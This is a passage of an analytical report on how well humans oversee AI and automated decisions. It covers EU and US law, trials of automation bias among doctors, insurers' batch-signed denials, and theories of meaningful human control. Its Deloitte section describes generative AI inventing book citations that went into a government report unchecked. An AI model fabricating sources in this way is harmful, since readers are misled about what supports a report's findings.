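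The amending law left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The law also requires the European Commission to cover Article 26 in its guidelines on high-risk systems. Those guidelines could eventually explain what support a reviewer needs.

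The Act's high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use when the duties begin only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs credit software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to comply with Article 14. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. This deadline should cover older tools in public courts.

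Article 22 is unchanged as of early December 2026. The AI Omnibus doesn't amend the GDPR, but a separate Commission proposal would. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the Commission's text, companies could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. National governments appear to have resisted the change, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, seemed to have dropped it.

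The Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission come next. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that a trade union institute's study concludes the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used one of those rights, access to their own data, to defend themselves against the company.

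### Two hundred recommendations a day

A loan officer at a European bank handles 200 machine recommendations a day and changes two of them. If she works eight hours without a break, she has an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

An override rate of 1% is compatible with both good and bad review. If the software made exactly two mistakes and she corrected both, her review was perfect. If it made 20, she caught at most a tenth of them. The average time is also uninformative. She might spend one minute on each of 180 routine applications and 15 minutes on each of the other 20. She would then really review the 20, but her review of the 180 might be little more than a formality. Article 22 protects individuals, so her care over the 20 doesn't make her decisions about the others human.

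| Test | Probable result for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| EU regulators' test | She passes on files where she can change the result and has considered the relevant data; the one-minute files are doubtful |
| SCHUFA | The recommendation may itself be the decision if nearly all its refusals stand, even if she reads each file |
| UK Act | Uncertain, but heavy reliance on profiling counts against her involvement being meaningful |
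| California rules, if they covered the loan | She passes on files where she analyses the output and other relevant information, and fails where she only glances at the score |
| AI Act, once it applies | The bank can comply despite the low override rate if she has the required training, authority, support and tools |

The bank would have a much stronger case under the regulators' test if its records showed that she opened the payslips and wrote down why she agreed with the software. Her two changes prove that she has the authority to disagree with it, but they show very little about the other 198 files. An applicant whose file was among those could reasonably ask what she looked at.

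If the bank fails the test, it can probably keep using its software by relying on the contract exception or on consent. For the contract exception, the bank would have to show that automation was necessary. Under either exception, the applicant would gain the right to have a person intervene. The legal remedy for an inadequate human check is therefore another human check, which will help only if the second person works differently from the first.

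### Is the law relying on a weak check?

In *Human Control over Automation*, the legal scholar Koulu (2020) argues that EU policymakers ignored studies of how people work with machines, which had shown that human control over automation often fails. The three policy documents she analysed still recommended human control as a protection, an emphasis she calls "insufficient and misguided". She also warns that once lawmakers turn oversight into rights and duties, it becomes harder to question whether it works.

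She wrote before the AI Act made oversight a legal duty. Article 14 addresses part of her criticism because it mentions automation bias and requires systems that people can understand and override. But knowing about the bias may not be enough to make reviewers more careful. None of the regimes in the table requires evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes, so a bank can satisfy them with a check that rarely improves a decision.

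A weak check can also do harm. If a court accepts it as human involvement, the applicant loses the protections of Article 22. If something goes wrong, the loan officer may take the blame for a system she barely influenced. The researcher Madeleine Elish, whom Koulu cites, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The main reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of human oversight. Koulu sets out several others from the legal literature, although she thinks scholars have not explained them in much depth. One is to ensure that someone answers for a decision, because the law holds people and organisations responsible. The philosopher John Danaher argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it. The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt argues that some things about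 a person cannot be calculated, and that being able to contest an automated decision helps to protect those things.

This reply is convincing when a complaint prompts the review. A loan officer working through 200 files has to look for rare mistakes without knowing where they are. In an appeal, the applicant tells the officer what the software missed, such as a new job that began after the software collected its data. Errors of omission are then much easier to find, because the applicant knows her own circumstances and has a strong reason to speak up. The appeal has value even if the refusal stands, as long as the officer considers the objection and gives reasons that the applicant can challenge.

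The reply is less convincing as a defence of routine approval. An officer who never opened the file can take formal responsibility for a refusal, but she can't explain it, and she gives the applicant no chance to answer it. Review on appeal also depends on people knowing that software was involved and having time to object. An applicant whose letter has a bank employee's name at the bottom may assume the employee made the decision.

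## How much control do doctors, insurers and consultants keep?

Doctors who consult a chatbot usually keep control of the diagnosis. Wrong advice misleads some of them, but they also reject much good advice. In health insurance, a company doctor may do little more than sign denials that software has prepared. Consultants have time to control what they publish, though at least one large firm failed to do so. The evidence is uneven because researchers have run randomised trials with doctors, but outsiders know about insurers mainly through journalists and lawsuits, and about consultants through a few embarrassing reports.

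### Doctors and wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed how strongly a machine's suggestions can influence experts. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results.

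| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected participants from trusting wrong suggestions. But the suggestions switched without warning from always right to wrong 30% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how badly trust can fail, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in a hospital.

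Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, and may have been about twice that on the three cases with wrong recommendations, since the other three had no errors.

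Automation bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The comparison group had correct advice, so the doctors with flawed advice also missed out on useful help. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake without advice.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses from every conversation, but the doctors saw them only in some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the doctor could see it and 39% of the time if not. Many of the doctors who seemed to follow the assistant would therefore have made the same mistake without it. The 17-point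 difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62% to 75%. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

The form of the advice also affects how often doctors repeat an AI's mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no help or GPT-4's answer in one of three forms. The wrong answers were mistakes GPT-4 had actually made. In those cases, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possibilities gave the list's top answer 63 to 80% of the time, compared with 25 to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis and 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning.

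Radiologists with the step-by-step reasoning were also the most accurate, scoring 12 points higher than those with no help. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that explanations make people accept wrong answers, but radiologists may know enough to spot a faulty step that a layperson would miss. However, GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and the advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases in which all three forms were equally right or wrong.

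### What training adds

A second Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested doctors who had been trained to use language models. Among the 58 who completed it, those with access to a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. An earlier American trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a difference of only about two points, which could have been chance.

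Both groups in the Pakistani trial received training, so the trial can't show what the training contributed. The two trials also differed in their doctors, cases and conventional resources. Everyone in the trial with planted errors had been trained too, and the errors still did damage. At most, these results suggest that training helps doctors use a model but doesn't make them immune to its mistakes.

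A warning about the particular case may work better than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who had AI training, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the judgments of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Doctors still make the diagnosis, but the other models influence which recommendations they examine closely. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make doctors less careful.

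### Citations that seem to support the answer

Doctors can misread the sources that are meant to let them check an AI's answer without trusting the AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

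| | Doctor thought at least one passage supported the AI | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These doctors were consciously overseeing the AI, yet 15 of the 23 who saw support for a wrong answer abandoned a correct one. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the claim is true. Lawyers face the same problem when a cited case is real but doesn't support the sentence it follows.

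The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages looked convincing. Doctors judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have read them generously because they already found the answer persuasive.

### Good advice that doctors turn down

Doctors often keep control when they would do better to give some up. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. Those who saw GPT-5's suggestions listed the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without AI. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. In 178 responses, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but participants corrected only 85 of these.

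Participants changed only one of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one after a bad suggestion, but this figure doesn't measure how often they resisted bad advice. The 69 appear to include all the answers that were right at first, and GPT-5 presumably agreed with most of those.

The same reluctance appeared with real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, worked with or without GPT-4o built into the patient record. The model read their notes automatically and raised a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful.

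Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinical officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' choice to follow it or not was unjustified in 72% of cases. Officers with AI kept better notes, but their patients did not do measurably better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a moderate benefit to a slight harm.

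The clinical officers had more control than the insurance reviewers described below, perhaps more than was good for their patients. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, which left little time to reconsider a treatment plan after an alert. Some officers may also have had good reasons they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford a test. The models in all of these trials now have stronger successors, so a doctor who ignores AI advice today is more likely to be rejecting a correct answer.

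### Two readers or one

The best evidence that AI can improve care without removing the doctor comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard screening or to AI-supported screening, in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

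According to ecancer, earlier analyses had found that radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and detected 29% more cancers, without more false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that come to light before the next round or within two years. There were 12% fewer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse, as it aimed to do. It did not establish that interval cancers fell, because the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

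A radiologist still looked at every image and decided whether to call the woman back, but the software controlled how much human attention each patient received. This delegates a lot to the software, but researchers could test the results by counting the cancers that the radiologists and software together missed. The trial doesn't show how often radiologists deferred to the software when it marked an image wrongly. Screening could work well on average even if some radiologists made the same mistake as those in Dratsch's experiment.

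### When the software is off

Doctors who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

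The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to lose a skill. They may have looked less hard because they had got used to software that points out growths. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without it. If so, the habit might be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill, but either way doctors would miss more growths.

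The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The researchers had no record of how long each examination took, which would have helped to test this. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which might have drifted down anyway. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

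Researchers who followed endoscopists for longer have since reported no decline in detection and no sign of lost skill, though they want larger studies before drawing a firm conclusion. Budzyń and colleagues also raised the possibility that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already weakened the skills of doctors in the comparison groups. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) considers this hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before.

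### Denials signed in seconds

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A program picked out claims for tests and procedures that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor then rejected them. According to internal documents obtained by ProPublica, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

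At that rate, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work for 16 doctors. Cigna disputed the report, saying the process sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. Patients could still have to pay the bill, though.

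If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors exercised almost no control over individual denials. They were a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since a denial needed their signature, but nobody can compare a claim with a medical history in 1.2 seconds. Whoever wrote the list of accepted procedures decided these claims in advance. That person may have been a doctor with good reasons, and a mismatch of codes may often justify a denial. But a rule can't account for the patient whose unusual history made the test necessary. The figures come from reporting, and no court has tested them at trial.

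### What courts have decided about nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns its nH Predict tool, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Former patients and the families of some who died allege that the company violated its insurance agreements by using the tool to cut off care. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the public health cover for older Americans.

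InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the health news site STAT that managers set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that margin is less than five hours. Staff had practically no room to disagree with the tool if the target applied to each patient, but if it applied to their average, they could have given one patient more time by giving another less.

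The patients also allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The 90% figure can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth rejects the patients' whole account. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

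No court had decided who is right as of the latest filings, from August 2026. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims in February 2025, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach-of-contract claim continue. The plan documents said clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the patients can argue that UnitedHealth broke its promise if a program made those decisions instead. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a broad range of documents about its use of AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

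The next major step is class certification, which decides whether the named patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, moved the deadline for the patients' expert evidence on class certification to September 14. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The order to disclose documents is important because those documents could show how often staff departed from the projection, but the order isn't a finding that staff failed to depart from it.

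### Laws that require a clinician

Several American lawmakers have responded by allowing only clinicians to deny care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer may still use AI, but the tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances and can't base its result solely on group data.

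This would prevent a program from issuing denials alone. It may not prevent batch signing, because doctors had signed the Cigna denials. To rule that out, a court would have to read "deny" as requiring the doctor to consider the case, and the statute sets no minimum time for that. Arizona's law is more explicit. Since July 2026, a medical director there must review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Even so, a regulator would need time records or the doctor's notes to tell whether the review happened.

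State laws of this kind also give little help to the patients suing UnitedHealth, because federal rules largely govern Medicare Advantage. Federal guidance from 2024 allows an insurer to use software to predict the length of a stay, but not to end care based on that prediction alone. How much this limits insurers depends heavily on what counts as relying on the prediction "alone", and Europe's rule on solely automated decisions raises a similar question.

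### A report with books that nobody wrote

In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte's Australian firm to review the computer system behind automatic penalties for welfare recipients. The firm had months to check its work before delivering the final 237-page report, dated July 4, 2025. On August 22 a journalist emailed the department on behalf of a welfare academic who had noticed false references in the report. The department released the email under freedom of information law in *Documents released under FOI*.

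The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and, according to the journalist, cited it for a point about software design that had little to do with Carney's argument. Deloitte later corrected errors in its summary of a Federal Court case. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, also attributes the discovery to a researcher, not to the firm or its client.

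The client department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The client said nobody had told it that AI was the cause. An AI asked to fill a gap in a footnote can end up choosing the source, but completing a citation can look like clerical work, which may be why nobody checked it.

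The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about a fifth of the roughly A$440,000 contract. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. This may be true, since the consultants could have reached their conclusions by testing the system and added the references afterwards. In that case, the references never supported the findings, though readers had been led to think they did.

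In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a similar problem with a Deloitte report for a Canadian government. Two cases can't show how common the problem is. Most consulting work is private, so outside experts can't check it for citations to invented books.

### Why the professions differ

Four conditions seem to account for much of the difference in control.

| | Doctor consulting AI | Insurance reviewer | Consultant |
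|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 11 minutes in the Kenyan clinics | 1.2 seconds at Cigna, by ProPublica's account | Months for a report |
| Feedback on errors | Sometimes quick, but years late for a missed cancer | Mainly from appeals | From clients and outside readers, if they check |
| Who gains from speed | The clinic and waiting patients | The insurer, which also saves the cost of care it wrongly denies | The firm, if its fee is fixed |
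| Who can object | The patient, often in the room | The patient, by appealing | The client; people whom the advice affects may never see it |

The time professionals have to review a decision limits how much control they can have over it. Even a conscientious Cigna doctor could not have reviewed a claim in 1.2 seconds. But Deloitte's errors show that people with enough time don't always check the work, especially when they regard a task as clerical.

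Incentives affect whether people use the time they have to check an AI's output. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis usually gains nothing from it and may have to face the patient again. An insurer saves money when a reviewer wrongly upholds a denial and loses money when she wrongly approves a claim. Insurers therefore have less reason to look for wrongful denials than for wrongful approvals, though this doesn't prove that Cigna or UnitedHealth meant to deny valid claims. A consulting firm on a fixed fee also saves money by checking less, but it risks its reputation with the next client.

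The people affected could correct this if enough of them complained. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and the patients' figure of a 0.2% appeal rate is right. Only about two patients appeal, so at least 98 wrong denials stand, and the reviewer hears almost nothing about her mistakes. Low appeal rates therefore also harm future patients, because the insurer gets little evidence that its software or staff are making mistakes.

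These conditions tend to occur together, so comparing three professions can't show which condition matters most. Differences within medicine help a little. A family doctor may learn within days that a treatment failed, while an endoscopist who overlooks a growth may not find out for years, if at all. The endoscopists had the patient in front of them and no obvious reason to want to miss a growth, yet their detection rate fell. If their use of AI was the cause, good intentions and direct contact with the patient were not enough to prevent the decline.

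## What must a reviewer know, be able to do and intend?

A reviewer must be able to change the result, know enough to tell when it needs changing, be alert enough to act on that knowledge, and want to get the result right. Researchers in philosophy, law and psychology have reached roughly this list, mostly by asking when it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine did. They don't specify how much control, knowledge, alertness or motivation a reviewer needs, but the list helps explain why a particular review failed and who should answer for it.

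### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and governments widely agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but had no detailed account of what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

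Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. For example, a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies sorted new photographs correctly, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking, and a reviewer has to ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different.

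Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, even though the organisation as a whole has the necessary understanding.

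Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that people can control a system from a distance, and that someone in the loop may control nothing if her job is just to press a button whenever a light comes on. They also accept that a system under meaningful control can be used for bad ends. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because she controls it.

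### Two lawyers

Suppose the tenant's lawyer signs the agent's brief without reading it. The agent left out the landlord's reply, so the brief would probably have read the same if the landlord had never replied. That reply may be the tenant's best fact, so the brief fails to track a reason that matters. It may not track the lawyer's reasons either. She might think the point about lateness is weak, but the agent spent most of the brief on it.

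The lawyer has not read the brief, but she meets half of the tracing condition because she knows the court will hold her responsible for it. She could meet the other half if she had tested the agent on dozens of similar motions and knew where it tends to fail. This result is lenient because the condition assesses the whole system, and a system that usually responds to the right reasons can still miss them in the one brief the tenant cares about. Courts are stricter, because a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has inquired into that particular filing.

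Another lawyer reads every word of her brief but can't judge the argument because it depends on bankruptcy law, which she has never practised. She is more conscientious and would catch a wrong name or a missing page. But she would sign an unsound argument as readily as a sound one, so her approval is weak evidence that the argument is right. Tracing also fails unless a colleague understands what the agent does badly in bankruptcy cases.

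She could still have asked a bankruptcy lawyer to read the brief. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar duty for pilots, who must check before a flight, or have someone check for them, that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and later can't avoid a collision is responsible because of the earlier failure, much as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he was too drunk to prevent. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult. For a drafting agent, that would presumably include letting lawyers find out which documents it opened.

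### Four ways for oversight to fail

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. It concludes that a reviewer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job.

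**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference. A factory worker whose stop button is broken lacks it, and so does a reviewer whose corrections nobody acts on. An unattractive option still counts, such as pressing a button that halts an entire production line. A reviewer who may overrule the software but misses her target whenever she does so therefore has causal power, although if the penalty is severe enough, this differs little in practice from having none.

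**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a problem and choose a remedy. The lawyer with the bankruptcy brief lacks it. Sterz and colleagues point out that understanding a system's input can matter as much as understanding its output, yet the list of abilities in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions only the output. In the tenant's case, the landlord's reply is in the case file, which is the system's input.

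**Self-control** means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. A firm that has a lawyer review her twentieth brief of the day at midnight should expect that she may miss something, however disciplined she is.

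**Fitting intentions** are the ones the role calls for. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could override it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has the necessary power, knowledge and self-control but uses them to make the results worse. Conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. A manager who must hire the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's rankings may neglect the second task whenever it seems to interfere with the first. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad or conflicting intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work would make good intentions more likely.

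The AI Act barely addresses reviewers' intentions. This is understandable, since a regulator can't inspect motives, but it could check what reviewers are paid for.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. Taken literally, this would excuse the lawyer who signs a brief without reading it, because she doesn't know what it says. Hardly anyone would accept that excuse, because she chose not to know, just as the drunk driver chose to drink. The lawyer with the bankruptcy brief has a better excuse, but only if she had no reason to suspect that the subject was beyond her.

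Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions can improve or worsen their reviews. A reviewer who expects questions may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report whenever she overrides the software, she may let a doubtful result through because she can't think of a good enough explanation. The online workers who had to supply a correction for every figure they rejected also rejected fewer figures overall.

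Reviewers who lack a real choice may also feel less responsible. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash, than participants with a choice. The experiment measured feelings, not performance, but an employer who wants reviewers to care about the outcome should probably give them some power over it.

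### Checking an argument without knowing where it came from

A lawyer can't see how a language model arrived at an argument, and scientists who use machine learning have the same problem with its predictions. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) adapts tracking and tracing to scientists' work. Scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it responds to the standards of their field and they can follow how it works. They lose some of this control when, for instance, a system classifies medical images as cancer by relying on non-medical information accidentally left in them.

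The philosopher Paul Humphreys feared that machine learning would push people out of the centre of science, because they often can't translate what a model has learned into concepts they understand. Ratti replies that this inability matters for some goals but not others. Biologists can't turn an opaque model of cancer genetics into an explanation of how the disease works. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's categories with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the model formed those categories.

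By this reasoning, a legal argument should be easier to control than a tumour classification, because its steps are on the page. The lawyer can check whether the lease contains the clause, whether the court decided what the brief claims, and whether the conclusion follows. The answers don't depend on where the argument came from, just as checking every line of a proof doesn't require knowing how the mathematician found it. Lawyers have long used arguments from textbooks and from colleagues who couldn't remember where they got them. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, add that a lawyer's work can be measured fairly well by whether it convinces judges and other lawyers.

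But legal arguments differ from proofs in a way that matters here. Adding a premise to a valid proof never makes it invalid, while one more fact can defeat a good legal argument. Take the landlord's case against the tenant:

1. The lease requires a written demand before the tenant can sue.
2. An email is not a written demand, and the tenant sent nothing else.
3. The claim therefore fails.

The landlord's reply may defeat the conclusion even if both premises are true, but nothing in these three lines hints at that reply. Similarly, a legal brief might describe five real cases accurately but omit another 20 that went the other way. A reader can judge from the text how well the writer used the selected material, but not whether the selection was sound.

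An opponent can supply some of what is missing, but the landlord's lawyers have no reason to raise the tenant's best argument. The judge may not raise it either, because judges, as Valvoda and colleagues observe, consider the claims the parties bring, not every law that might apply. An insurer's denial or a consultant's report may face no opponent.

A person can therefore control the reasoning in an argument from its text alone, even without knowing how the argument was produced. To control the selection of material behind it, she also needs to know the material the model selected from, but she doesn't need to understand the model's inner workings. She can read a two-hour case file in full but not the whole of case law, so her control over the choice of authorities will always be partial, as it was when she relied on an index or a research assistant.

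Ratti also warns that tools can change the standards people use to judge them. Molecular biologists want explanations, but opaque models are better at prediction and classification, so using them pushes biologists towards those goals. Similarly, if agents write well-cited briefs and citations are the easiest thing to check, a law firm may start to judge briefs mainly by their citations and ask less often whether they make the right argument.

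### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he argued that the less people can control what a complex machine does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Matthias thought that society would have to either live with the gap or give up machines that learn, which he considered unrealistic. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes avoiding such gaps as the purpose of meaningful human control.

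Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

- **Culpability:** nobody can fairly take the blame for a harm, because nobody could have predicted or prevented it.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their own actions to others, such as a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public body.
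- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

Bureaucracies and companies created gaps in culpability long before machine learning existed. The rules on signing court filings largely prevent such gaps, because under them there is always someone to blame. The rules do less for moral accountability, since a court can fine a lawyer for signing a brief she hasn't read, but the fine doesn't enable her to tell the tenant why the brief ignored the landlord's reply.

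Always having somebody to blame also risks turning a person with little control into a moral crumple zone. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral one protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest operator.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Plant managers had also neglected a recurring fault in the pipes. Even so, the press concentrated on human error, meaning the operators' errors.

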